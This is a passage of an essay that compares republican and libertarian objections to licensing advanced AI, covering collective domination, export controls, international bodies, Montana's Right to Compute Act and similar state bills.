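Simpson adds a more realistic case. In parts of rural India, upper-caste mobs have lynched Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, for taking water from a shared well. Simpson imagines a village where everyone has come to reject caste, so a Dalit can fetch water without fear. His safety still depends on his neighbours' convictions, which could change.

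A republican might reply that the three kind masters have no power over the slave until two of them join forces. Simpson answers that people often have powers together that none of them has alone. Holidaymakers on a beach can form a human chain to save a swimmer, and it would be odd to say they lacked this power until they had linked arms. The people's power to resist a government is also collective, since nobody can carry out a revolution alone. So if the kind masters have no power because they haven't joined forces, a public that isn't currently resisting has no power over the state. If the public's power is real, so is the power of the masters and of any crowd that could gang up on someone.

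Simpson argues that giving everyone an equal say doesn't solve the problem, because a gang that turns on one of its members may have given him an equal vote in the decision.

Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's civic virtue, and that people with strong enough inner restraints don't threaten anyone's freedom. This would weaken the objection to AI licensing more than the puzzle about the masters does. A conscientious licensing director may then not threaten developers' freedom, and evidence of her good character would be relevant to the complaint.

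In Kolodny's version, the public has to do even less. As Pettit quotes him, if the people wanted to harm someone, "all it needs to do is lift its check on the state". The state would then do the harm. A public that protects an unpopular AI researcher from a hostile ministry could expose him to harm by no longer restraining the ministry.

### When a crowd has power

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, their reply to Simpson, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept most of the steps in his argument. They agree that self-restraint doesn't remove domination, and that nobody could escape domination if every possible combination of people had real power. But they deny that every possible combination has such power.

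Lovett and Pettit imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully, but one alone could not. Suppose two of her neighbours want to. They still can't do it until each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and they both have a time and place in mind. Neither can easily find out what the other wants, because in a healthy society it is risky to ask a neighbour to help attack a jogger. So the two don't dominate her. Lovett and Pettit use the term "capable team" for people who already meet these conditions and lack only the wish to interfere, and they hold that such a team does dominate.

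Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the same point with game theory. In a simplified version of their model, two people can stop a third from doing something only if both act. Suppose each gains 3 if she is stopped and loses 1 by acting. If both act, each ends up with 2. If only one acts, he loses 1, and if neither acts, both get 0. Each does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so there are two stable outcomes: both act, or neither does. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither will act, even if stopping her is worth 300 to each of them. Ingham and Lovett say that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members would act together once they all cared enough, which most crowds of strangers would not do.

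This changes the conclusion about the village. If everyone there believes that everyone else rejects caste, a villager who privately went back to the old view would expect no help and would probably do nothing. Ingham and Lovett say that these villagers don't dominate the Dalit. But if people in the area are known to enforce caste rules together, the villagers at the well today do dominate him, even if they happen to be exceptions who would never harm him.

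The reply works well against the claim that any crowd dominates everyone in it. Even Simpson calls it "a triumph of governance" when spontaneous group violence is unlikely, and Lovett and Pettit quote the remark with approval. The reply works less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters could easily reach an understanding, and that the slave may have good reason to fear them. They say he should fear the probability that the masters will form a team, since they don't yet have a team's power, but that distinction makes little difference to the slave.

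Small groups matter for AI because one popular safeguard is to require several officials to agree. Suppose that halting a model takes the signatures of both the Commerce Secretary and the Homeland Security Secretary. They work for the same president, know each other's views and have a form to sign, so they are able to act together even if they never have. Requiring the second signature makes a shutdown less likely, but together they can still order one at will. Requiring a signature from someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge, would be a better safeguard.

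To control its government, a public must also be able to act together. Lovett and Pettit think it can if people who protest against an abuse of power can expect others to back them. Independent civic groups help, and so do memories of successful protests, which show people what to do next time. These conditions may fail where the authorities intimidate protesters or where people have stopped caring about politics. Ingham and Lovett likewise assume that citizens care enough about the law to defend it. This supports part of Simpson's argument, because people's freedom from the state then depends on their neighbours' public spirit as well as on institutions.

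### Staying at home

Pettit's 2026 paper answers Kolodny by distinguishing groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out plans they already have. A local council that looks after public safety can decide what to do about almost any danger. The lifeguards it hires have a few set responses to particular dangers, such as a current carrying someone out to sea. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifeguards. The constitution and the law give them ways to elect representatives, go to court and protest, but none of these lets the people as a whole interfere with one person. In a comparison he borrows from Lovett, drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but the rules don't give them any way to attack cyclists together.

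Pettit rejects Kolodny's argument about lifting the check for the same reason. Having a plan for checking the state doesn't give people a plan for stopping. Drivers who all keep to the right, for example, couldn't all agree tomorrow to stop, because nobody has told them what everyone would do instead.

This seems right about deliberate action, but a check on the state can fail without anyone deciding to lift it. If a ministry targets a researcher whom most people dislike, many who would normally protest may not bother. Pettit can say that the public doesn't dominate the researcher, since it never formed a will to harm him. But the ministry can now do as it likes with him, so it dominates him. Kolodny may have identified the wrong master, but his argument does show that popular control protects someone only if enough people would protest on his behalf. An AI licensing system therefore has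 to be judged by how it would treat an applicant nobody likes.

Pettit concedes that a people used to acting together might also do so outside the constitution, as Americans did when they replaced theirs in 1787, and might end up persecuting a minority. But he argues that the people don't have this power yet, just as plotters who haven't organised don't, so it should worry anyone only as far as it is probable. Even by republican standards, then, the warning that a future mass movement could rewrite the constitution and turn the licensing agency on its enemies counts against licensing only as far as that outcome is likely.

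### Developers who lose every vote

Lovett and Pettit's defense covers people whom strangers might pick on at random, but they accept that a known minority can be in a much worse position. In their example, a Black customer walks into a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white customers tells him to leave, the rest will back the order. The white customers are a capable team, and they dominate him even if no one tells him to leave.

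Open-source developers, who publish AI models for anyone to download and alter, have suffered nothing comparable, but they could become a lasting political minority. Suppose that they and their supporters are one voter in a hundred, and that over ten years the legislature passes ten laws restricting what they may publish, each over their objections. The majority doesn't face the difficulty that the two neighbours in the park did, because its members can learn what the others want from elections and party platforms, and a bill is a plan ready to carry out. Pettit's reply still holds to some extent, because a good constitution offers no procedure for punishing one named developer. But the majority could still outvote the developers to ban the publication of powerful models, since such a ban would be general in its wording and would burden hardly anyone outside this group.

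Ingham and Lovett acknowledge that popular control mostly transfers discretion from officials to majorities instead of removing it. They don't settle whether this leaves some people dominated. One answer they mention is Pettit's example of Andrea, who isn't dominated when Bob keeps her alcohol locked up on her own instructions. The developers' case is more like one in which Andrea's four housemates, not Andrea, gave Bob the instructions.

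Kolodny's account of democracy gives the developers equality without much protection. He thinks two people have equal influence when their votes would be equally likely to decide the result if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. On a committee of five, each member's vote is decisive in 6 of the 16 possible patterns of the other votes. If four members always vote together against the fifth, she always loses. Her influence still counts as equal because the formula doesn't depend on how people actually vote, and Kolodny admits that it allows such cases. He can add that no one on the committee ranks above her, since none of the other four could change a result alone either.

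Pettit's tough-luck test requires more than this. Ten defeats in a row aren't bad luck in the ordinary sense, since the odds against losing ten coin tosses in a row are more than a thousand to one. But a long run of defeats doesn't prove ill will, because people who want to sell fireworks to children will also, rightly, lose every vote.

Whether the developers have a republican complaint depends on why they keep losing. Suppose they show that a ban covers models too weak to help anyone make a weapon, and propose a higher threshold. If legislators examine the evidence and explain why they disagree, the developers have only lost an argument, even if the legislators were wrong. If legislators never look at the evidence because developers are one voter in a hundred and can't threaten their reelection, the developers do have a republican complaint. The law could address that complaint by requiring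 the agency to reply to written objections and by letting courts strike down restrictions that go further than the danger warrants. Courts can protect developers most when a restriction affects an undoubted basic liberty, such as publishing a paper. They may do less to protect the publication of model weights, because it is uncertain whether that is a basic liberty.

### People with no vote

Open-source developers can at least vote, sue and march, but a foreigner who depends on American chips usually can't do any of these with much effect.

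Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely while limiting sales to most of the world. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, two days before companies had to start complying. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to consider them case by case. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules under which courts review agencies, so even American sellers have little chance of overturning one.

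Officials could therefore change what a university in Nairobi or a company in Jakarta could buy, and then change it back, without answering to anyone there. It is less clear whether this is domination. Pettit says that a state which refuses to admit foreigners doesn't dominate them in any straightforward way, because it isn't imposing its laws on them. By the same reasoning, a country that declines to sell its chips has only declined to make an offer. But American export rules also cover many chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. When Washington stops a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a buyer in a third country, it removes an option that both had agreed on, which is interference on Pettit's definition.

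The interference must still affect a basic liberty, which it may not do if people can rent computing power online or use slightly older chips. Someone who relies on a foreign model for her work could lose more from an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026. That order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including permanent residents, who belong to the society on Pettit's account but can't vote in federal elections. They have the clearest complaint, since the order treated them differently from their neighbours because of their nationality.

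When republicans consider people abroad, they usually focus on states rather than individuals. Pettit argues that each people should have a state that represents it, and that no other state should be able to interfere in its affairs at will. Weaker states can protect themselves by combining and working through international bodies. The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni also want to protect free states, but they put more weight on institutions above the state, because global markets and powerful neighbours can stop a government from doing what its citizens want.

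On this approach, how far Washington dominates other countries depends partly on what they can do in return. The only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips is Dutch, so American officials have to bargain with the Dutch government. Kenya has no comparable bargaining power. Bargaining power is a poor substitute for rules, however, because two countries that can each cripple the other's industry are rather like the two gunslingers, neither of whom can feel secure.

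A single national AI project would make other countries far more dependent on the country that ran it. Suppose the United States alone built the most advanced AI and gave every country new medicines and free access to its models. Other countries would be better off, perhaps enormously, but their hospitals and ministries would come to rely on systems that the US government could withdraw during a trade dispute. American voters, however well they controlled the project, would have no reason to control it on Kenya's behalf. Popular control at home would therefore not answer the complaint of people abroad. It could even make their position harder to change, because a president who made concessions to foreigners might lose votes.

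### An international licensing body

An international body that licensed advanced AI would give people outside the leading countries some say, which they now lack, but they might not be able to control it. Lovett and Pettit leave aside whether international institutions might control states, and their conditions for a capable public are hard to meet worldwide. There are no global elections, and few people have ever joined a protest against an international agency or would know who else would join one.

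The body's member governments would have to do most of the controlling, and it is hard to divide votes among them in a way that treats people equally. With one vote for each country, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, would count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Votes in proportion to population would favour China, whose citizens can't vote their government out. The countries that lead in AI would probably demand a veto. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has one and can use it to block action against itself.

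An international body with 190 member governments would affect Americans and Kenyans differently. If Congress passed a licensing law as accountable as the one sketched earlier, an American developer could appeal to a court and vote against the legislators who wrote the criteria. Moving the decision to the international body would leave her with less control. A Kenyan user would go from no say to a small one, through a government she can help elect. Both would lose the option of moving somewhere outside the body's rules.

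The developer would lose less if the body only set the danger thresholds and inspected the largest projects, while national regulators issued the licences, because she could still challenge a refusal in her own courts. The user would gain more if anyone harmed by a decision could bring a complaint to an independent panel, whatever her government thought of it. One vote among 190 will rarely change an outcome, but a good argument before a panel might.

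All of this assumes that the body could overrule the United States and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, but the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons. If an AI agency worked the same way, smaller countries would give up the right to build advanced systems but still depend on the two countries that had them. That would be worse for them than having no agency, unless its inspectors also protected them from something more dangerous than American or Chinese control.

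## How the libertarian objection to licensing differs

If a country solved all these problems at home, voters would choose the legislators who wrote its licensing criteria, independent judges would hear appeals, and the agency would answer objections from unpopular minorities. Pettit would then have few objections, but a libertarian would still object. Libertarians think people may do as they like with themselves and their property as long as they respect the rights of others. They therefore think that making people ask permission to do something peaceful wrongs them, even if the official they ask is impartial and always says yes. In *Right to Compute Explained*, the State Policy Network, a group of free-market think tanks, complains in this spirit that government has turned lawful computing into "a permissioned activity".

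### Permission to use what one owns

Robert Nozick gave this view its best-known defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, for example by making it, buying it or receiving it as a gift, and that nobody else may decide how they use it unless the use violates someone's rights. If a programmer buys chips and trains a translation model on them in her garage, she has taken nothing from anyone. Under a licensing law, she faces a fine or prison for doing this without a licence. On Nozick's view, it makes no difference whether a minister, a judge or the voters imposed that requirement.

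Nozick also told a story aimed at people who think democracy makes the difference. A slave's cruel master grows kinder, then demands only three days' work a week, then lets his slaves take jobs in the city in return for part of their wages. Next, the master lets his ten thousand other slaves decide by vote what everyone must do. They allow the man to argue with them, then to vote if they are tied, and finally to vote along with everyone else. Nozick asks at which step the man stopped being a slave.

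Pettit could agree that the man in Nozick's story is still unfree at the end. The ten thousand can order him to do anything they like, no court protects him, and he can't leave. The story is a good argument against anyone who thinks a vote is enough to make people free, but Pettit doesn't think that. Nozick goes further. He thinks even a well-designed democracy wrongs people when it does more than protect their rights. On his view, a developer who could appeal, vote and see every rule in advance would still have a complaint if the rules forbade her to do something harmless.

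The difficulty for the libertarian objection is that some uses of AI may be harmful. Nozick pointed out that owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to leave it in another person's chest, and owning a model likewise doesn't entitle anyone to release it knowing that it will help a terrorist. He also allowed people to forbid some actions that only risk harming others, such as driving by an epileptic who might have a seizure at the wheel. Nozick thought they should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary activity and losing it puts him at a serious disadvantage. They would owe nothing to someone they had stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

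Using an AI model at work may soon be as ordinary as driving, so Nozick's principle suggests that people who lose access to one as a precaution should get help replacing it. Training a model that could design a pathogen is closer to Russian roulette. A follower of Nozick could therefore accept some restrictions on dangerous AI while rejecting a general licensing requirement. How far the objection applies depends on how many models are actually dangerous.

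### Interference and domination in four cases

Interference and domination can occur together, separately, or not at all, so there are four possible cases. The examples assume that the models are safe enough for the law to permit them.

| | No arbitrary power | Arbitrary power |
|---|---|---|
| **Interference** | A developer must get a licence, but the criteria are public and she can contest a refusal in court | An official orders a developer to withdraw a model and doesn't have to justify the order to anyone |
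| **No interference** | A programmer runs an open model on her own computer, and neither the state nor any company can stop her at will | An official could shut any laboratory but never does, or a company could cut off any user at will but doesn't |

Republicans object to power that the people subject to it cannot contest, at least when it reaches their basic liberties. Libertarians object to interference, mainly by the government. They therefore disagree most clearly about a licence that developers can contest. Pettit need not object to such a licence, whereas Nozick would say that it violates the developer's rights however fairly officials apply it.

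Nozick and Pettit would both object to an official who withdraws a model without justification. Nozick would object because the official stops people from using their property, and Pettit because nobody can check the official's decisions. If a court could review every order, Pettit's objection would weaken or disappear, but Nozick's would remain.

A libertarian has more trouble than a republican objecting to an official who can shut laboratories but never does. Nozick could say that the official has no right to the power, since no private citizen may close a peaceful neighbour's business and the state can have only the powers that individuals could have given it. But as long as the official neither uses the power nor threatens to, it is hard to say whose property rights he has violated. Pettit can object easily, because on his account the researchers are already dominated.

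Nozick and Pettit disagree more sharply about a company that could cut off its users. If its contract lets it close accounts without giving a reason, Nozick would see no violation of rights even if it did close them, because the company is only deciding what to do with its own computers. The users are free to make a different contract with someone else. To Pettit, a user who can't write, study or run her business without the company's model is at the company's mercy, even if she agreed to the contract.

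Libertarians and republicans would both approve of a programmer having her own copy of an open model. But Pettit would also ask whether her position is secure. If the maker of her chips could disable them remotely, she would be under the company's power even while her computer worked as before.

### Hayek and the arbitrary will of others

These contrasts work less well for Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist whom libertarians cite about as often as Nozick. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek described freedom with an old phrase, "independence of the arbitrary will of another", which is close to Pettit's own description. He thought one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that she has to serve his ends to avoid something worse. A boss who could ruin an employee might coerce her this way, and so might an official who could refuse licences as he pleased.

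Hayek thought that a law does not coerce people in the objectionable sense if it is general, known in advance and the same for everyone, because people can plan around it much as they plan around the weather. He accepted that the state might restrict some trades, such as selling poisons or firearms, to people with certain qualifications, provided that anyone with those qualifications could get an independent court to enforce their right to practise. An AI licence could meet that condition, so Hayek might have accepted the contestable licence that Nozick would reject.

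Hayek and Pettit differ mainly on what makes power safe. Hayek relied on general rules and independent judges, which puts him close to Frank Lovett, and he warned that a people could vote itself into dependence on a tyrant. He would probably have disliked Representative Jayapal's charter proposal as much as Pettit would, because it would have Congress vote on named companies. But Pettit also wants the public to be able to change the rules, which Hayek valued less.

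Critics such as the libertarian Ronald Hamowy replied that general rules can be oppressive. A law forbidding everyone to travel abroad is general, and so is one forbidding everyone to publish AI models. Hayek answered that lawmakers who have to live under their own rules will rarely make them harsh. That is more reassuring about travel than about AI, because few legislators train models. On Nozick's view, a ban on publishing models is wrong if the models are harmless, whereas Hayek needs a further reason to oppose it.

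Hayek also argues that nobody knows enough to plan other people's activities well. A licensing office can't tell which of a thousand projects will lead to a useful discovery, so it is better to let people try things. This argument is largely about results, so evidence could weaken it. If licensing officials proved very good at identifying dangerous projects and seldom delayed useful ones, Hayek's followers would have one less reason to oppose licensing, though they could still object if the officials had too much discretion.

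### Montana's right to compute

Montana has put a version of the libertarian objection into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act covers hardware, software, algorithms and networks, and it counts permits and tests as restrictions, so a state licence for training AI models would have to meet that standard. The legislature based the right on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression.

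Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Act on April 16, 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies its test as strict scrutiny, which American courts generally reserve for fundamental rights such as freedom of speech. The government has to prove its case, and it rarely succeeds. Pluribus News's *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana whose board includes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov.

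Under the Act, operators of AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water systems, only have to write a reasonable risk management policy, and they can do it after putting the system into use. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but Montana Legislature records show that Zolnikov himself requested an amendment removing this duty. Some people still describe the Act as requiring a shutdown mechanism, including the Mackinac Center (2026), a Michigan think tank that wants its own state to copy Montana. The mistake may come from LegiScan's *MT SB212*, a bill-tracking page that still lists the Act under a short title mentioning shutdowns.

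The enacted law also allows more reasons for restricting computing than the first version, which treated only interests in public health or safety as compelling. The legislature deleted that limit, so any interest of the highest order in protecting the public may now count, if the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include dealing with fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centers.

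The Act binds only state and local government, so none of the federal proposals of 2026 would have to pass its test. It doesn't protect people from companies either. If an AI provider closes a Montana accountant's account without explanation, she has no claim under the Act. A libertarian would say this is correct, while a republican would say the Act protects her from only one of the two parties that might dominate her.

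Even against the state, the Act may protect people less than it appears to. It covers only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later majority could amend or repeal. The legislature has suggested that the right is already implicit in the constitution, and if the courts agreed, later majorities would find it harder to remove. Unless they do, the Act protects Montanans much better from towns and agencies than from the legislature.

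### How the test depends on evidence

Nozick's right and Montana's differ most when a restriction would work. Montana's Act lets the government justify such a restriction by showing that it is necessary.

Suppose Montana required a permit to train any model above a certain size, to stop people from making models that could help design a pathogen. If a developer sued, the judge would probably agree that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest. The state would then have to prove that the permit is necessary and that no narrower rule would protect the public as well.

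Suppose the rule covers a hundred models, and tests find that only the ten largest give any real help with pathogens. Requiring permits for only those ten would protect the public just as well, so the wider rule should fail. If tests two years later find that models half that size have become just as dangerous, the state could defend a wider rule, even though the developer's legal right hasn't changed. Evidence that companies' own safeguards stop such misuse would count against requiring permits at all.

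Someone who opposes AI licensing because it would violate the right to compute is therefore making a claim that would be false if licensing passed the test. They may also believe, with Nozick, that licensing would be wrong even then, but in that case they are appealing to a moral right that Montana has not enacted.

The judge applying the Act would look at how dangerous the models are and what else might work, while a republican such as Pettit would ask who can overrule the official issuing the permits. A law could cover exactly the ten dangerous models and still let an official grant or refuse permits as he pleased. The developer could argue that a rule with clear criteria would be less restrictive, but the Act has no provision on whether unchecked discretion is itself a fault.

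American free speech law is closer to the republican view on this point. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a city ordinance that gave the mayor wide discretion over permits for newspaper racks on public property, although the newspaper had not applied for a permit. The Court reasoned that such discretion can lead publishers to censor themselves even if the official never abuses it. If publishing an AI model counts as speech, the same reasoning could apply to a licensing official who has never abused the power. But Carter and Kramer could accept this reasoning as readily as Pettit, because self-censorship is an effect of the power.

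### Ohio, New Hampshire and other states

Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* notes that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. It also reports that critics fear such laws would mainly benefit large corporations. Legislatures have been slow to pass the model bill. Arizona enacted a much narrower law in April 2025, which MultiState describes as stopping only local governments from restricting computing in people's homes.

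New Hampshire has considered the idea twice. Its House killed a proposed constitutional amendment by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. A bill like Montana's cleared a House committee 15 to 0 and passed the full House in March, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. It then went to "interim study", which usually means that legislators have shelved a bill, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists it as not having become law. In South Carolina, a similar bill was still in a House committee in late February 2026, according to BillTrack50.

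Ohio's bill would restrain fewer government bodies than Montana's. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would let agencies and local governments restrict the lawful use, development or possession of computing resources only if the restriction were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the bill exempts the General Assembly itself, so legislators could still pass restrictions that don't meet that test. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by mid-August. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the two-year session ends in December.

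Henry (2026), in *Lame duck data center legislation?*, reports that all 18 Ohio communities that voted in November on whether to curb or ban data centers chose to do so. If the Right to Compute Act passed, companies might be able to challenge these restrictions in court. A town could answer that it was preventing a public nuisance, which the bill accepts as a compelling interest, but a judge might ask whether limits on noise and water use would work as well as a ban.

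A libertarian should welcome such a lawsuit, because the landowner and the company had agreed on a peaceful use of the land and the neighbours voted to stop it. A republican would be more sympathetic to the town, because the vote is an example of popular control and running a large data center is not obviously a basic liberty. If the town had instead banned residents from using AI on their own computers, the republican would have much more reason to side with the people who sued.

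### What each objector would change

Some changes to an AI licensing law could satisfy one objector but not the other. Giving applicants published criteria, a hearing and an independent judge would meet most of Pettit's complaint and probably most of Hayek's. Nozick would think it an improvement only if it led to fewer refusals. Letting voters elect the licensing board would partly satisfy Pettit, as long as the law still protected applicants from favouritism. Hayek would worry that candidates would promise to punish particular companies, and Nozick would compare the voters to the ten thousand masters in his "Tale of the Slave".

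Nozick would prefer liability to licences. Developers could release what they liked but would have to pay for any harm they caused. Pettit could accept this too, if courts applied the rules equally and victims could afford to sue. But if a small company caused a disaster costing far more than it could pay, liability would do little for the victims. Both would therefore have some reason to stop such a release beforehand, Nozick because of the risk to other people's rights and Pettit because nobody should have that power over others.

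A rule requiring AI companies to give users notice, reasons and an appeal before closing their accounts would reduce domination. Nozick would see it as another interference with property, unless the companies had agreed to it. Hayek might make an exception for a company that people couldn't do without. His example was the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who can make the settlers do whatever he wants in return for water.

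The law closest to satisfying all three would require a licence only for models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Anyone who met the published safety conditions would have a right to a licence, enforceable in court. Followers of Nozick might still want compensation for people who lost an ordinary tool as a precaution. Pettit would want the public to be able to change the conditions, and he would ask what protects the accountant in Montana when her provider closes her account.

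## Reducing domination overall or refusing to impose it

Protecting the accountant in Montana would probably require giving a government agency the power to order AI companies to restore people's accounts. If nobody could check the agency, it would dominate her too, even if it freed her from domination by several companies. Whether a republican should accept such an agency depends on whether the state should minimize domination overall or refuse to dominate anyone itself.

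### Nozick's contrast

Nozick drew this distinction for rights. If respect for rights is a *goal to promote*, the state should minimize violations, even if it has to commit some itself. Rights can instead be *side-constraints*, which limit what anyone may do to people even when breaking one would prevent more violations of the same kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a killer who is about to murder three people and can be stopped only by killing an innocent fourth person. Someone who aimed to minimise murders would kill the fourth person. Nozick thought nobody may do so, because the right not to be killed protects each person from being used in this way, even to save others from murder.

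Pettit (2001), in *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*, gives the example of a fascist group that is gaining influence. If the group can speak freely, it will probably stir up so much hatred that minorities lose much of their own freedom of speech. A state that treated free speech as a goal would silence the group, while a state that treated it as a constraint would let the group speak. The constraint need not be absolute. Nozick left room for breaking one to avoid a catastrophe, but he didn't think the state may violate a right merely so that people respect that right more often.

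Individuals seldom face such choices, since few people could make the world more honest by lying. Pettit points out that governments face them much more often, because they can silence or detain people who would violate others' rights. He quotes Montesquieu, who thought that even the freest peoples must sometimes draw a veil over liberty for a moment.

### Why Pettit treats non-domination as a goal

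In *Republicanism*, the best-known source of the republican objection, Pettit treats non-domination as a goal that the state should promote, so he does not say that a state may never impose arbitrary power. McBride, in *Freedom as non-domination*, counts this consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one that best promotes what is valuable, as one of three parts of Pettit's theory. A critic of AI licensing could therefore keep Pettit's account of domination and reject his consequentialism.

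Pettit's main reason is that if people need protection from a certain wrong, they need it whoever commits it. Nozick had argued that each person has a separate life to lead, so the state may not sacrifice one for the benefit of others. Pettit agrees that this is a reason to respect people, but the people whom the state does not protect from private wrongdoers also have separate lives. He thinks Nozick still has to explain why the state should hold back when imposing a smaller sacrifice would stop other people from imposing a greater one.

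Pettit also thinks some popular defences of constraints actually appeal to results. One is that officials who are allowed to violate rights for good ends will become corrupt, and more violations will follow. Another is that citizens will feel secure only if the state respects even the fascists' rights. These are good reasons for binding the state, but they would disappear if the facts about corruption and public confidence were different.

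Pettit relies on a reason of this kind himself. He argues that a state can promote non-domination only if its officials aren't free to break the limits on their power whenever they calculate that doing so would reduce domination. Suppose an official in a compute agency thinks that secretly shutting down one overbearing company would leave the public freer. Pettit would want the law to stop her, even if she might be right. The goal of reducing domination guides decisions about whether to create the agency and what powers to give it, but its officials have to treat the limits on those powers as constraints.

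Pettit also doubts that anyone can say what the constraints require without considering consequences. Property is his main example. As Nozick noted, several people can share the rights over one thing, each deciding about different uses. Under one such system, the owner of a data center would decide everything about it except whether to allow the very largest training runs, which a public body would decide. An opponent who says that compute control violates property rights must explain why owners are entitled to undivided ownership. Pettit thinks the natural way to choose between property systems is to compare their effects. Nozick listed some good effects of private ownership, such as that someone with a new idea doesn't have to convince one small group to let them try it. That is a strong argument against a single AI project, but it is based on consequences.

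Pettit extends this argument to philosophers who derive principles from an imagined agreement. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and T. M. Scanlon asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject. Pettit replies that anyone who chooses principles because they are fair, or because everyone can accept them, must want as much fairness or acceptability as possible and is therefore pursuing a goal. This seems to be his weakest argument, because Scanlon could answer that a principle either survives everyone's reasonable objections or doesn't, and that nobody has to measure how much acceptability a society contains.

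### Independence as a right

Immanuel Kant thought everyone is born with one right, to be independent of other people's choices so far as this is compatible with the same independence for everyone else. Kolodny groups Kantians with republicans because both object to living under another's will. But a Kantian is less likely than a republican to accept some domination now in return for less of it overall.

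The philosopher Arthur Ripstein develops Kant's view in *Force and Freedom* (2009). In one of his examples, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed, and leaves without damaging anything. You may never find out. Ripstein thinks the stranger has still wronged you, because he used what is yours for his own purposes without your permission. If the stranger had also scared off two burglars while he was there, you might be grateful, but that would not have entitled him to enter.

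Ripstein follows Kant in thinking that people need a state, because without public laws and courts everyone would be subject to other people's private judgements about who owned what. The state also has to prevent some kinds of private dependence. If all land were private, for example, people could visit one another only with the landowners' permission, so the state must provide public roads. It may use force to do such things, but only under laws that treat everyone as equals, and officials may not use its power for their own purposes.

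Forst (2013), in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination*, bases his version of republicanism on a right to justification. He thinks that nobody may subject people to rules or powers that can't be justified to them as equals. Pettit, in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, describes what this requires as a democratic structure in which each person can seek such justification. A licensing office that gave no reasons would deny this to every applicant, and it could not make up for that by forcing five companies to give reasons to their customers.

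### One new power in place of five

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, everyone depends on AI systems from five companies. One company's system handles medical care, another's handles payments, and the others handle schooling, hiring and communication. Each company can cut anyone off at will. The government then takes control of the country's data centers and forbids the companies to cut people off. But the office that now allocates computing power can cut anyone off from any one of these systems, and nobody can overrule it.

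Suppose that the office has as much power over each person as one company had, and that the government cannot set up an office that courts and voters could control. Without the second assumption the case would be easy, because a controlled office would remove five arbitrary powers and add none.

Someone who wants to reduce domination overall, and measures it simply by counting arbitrary powers, will accept the uncontrolled office because it leaves everyone with one master instead of five. Someone who treats non-domination as a constraint will reject the office. They think the companies wrong people by holding such power, but that the government may not wrong people in the same way to stop them.

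| Change to the example | Promoter | Constraint-holder |
|---|---|---|
| The office removes only one private power | Indifferent | Rejects it |
| The office removes fifty private powers | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| The office has a 15 percent chance of removing the five, and otherwise removes none | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Each company has power over only a tenth of the population | Rejects it | Rejects it |
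| The office's computers also find a cure for a common cancer | Accepts it, as before | Rejects it, as before |
| Courts and voters control the office | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The promoter comes to oppose the office when the chance of success is 15 percent, because the office would then remove 0.75 private powers on average while adding one of its own. The office would be worth creating only if the chance were more than 20 percent.

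The number of people under each power matters too. In the original example, the five companies each have power over ten million people, so the office replaces fifty million relationships of domination with ten million. If each company has power over only one million people, the office ends five million such relationships and creates ten million.

A promoter also has to consider what the office's officials might do next. Suppose there is a one in four chance that they will use their position to acquire twenty more powers of the same size. On average the government would be adding 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 arbitrary powers to remove five, so the promoter should reject the office. A promoter with this worry might support the same rule as a constraint-holder, that governments may never create such offices. They would disagree only if the worry turned out to be mistaken, because the promoter would then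 accept the office.

Pettit might be less enthusiastic about the original office than someone who simply counts powers. He could call the change an improvement, but the people under the office would still fail his eyeball test, and none of them would yet be a free person, just as a slave with one master instead of five is still a slave. Removing the last arbitrary power would do more for their status than removing any of the first five, so he would have a strong reason to keep looking for an office that people could control.

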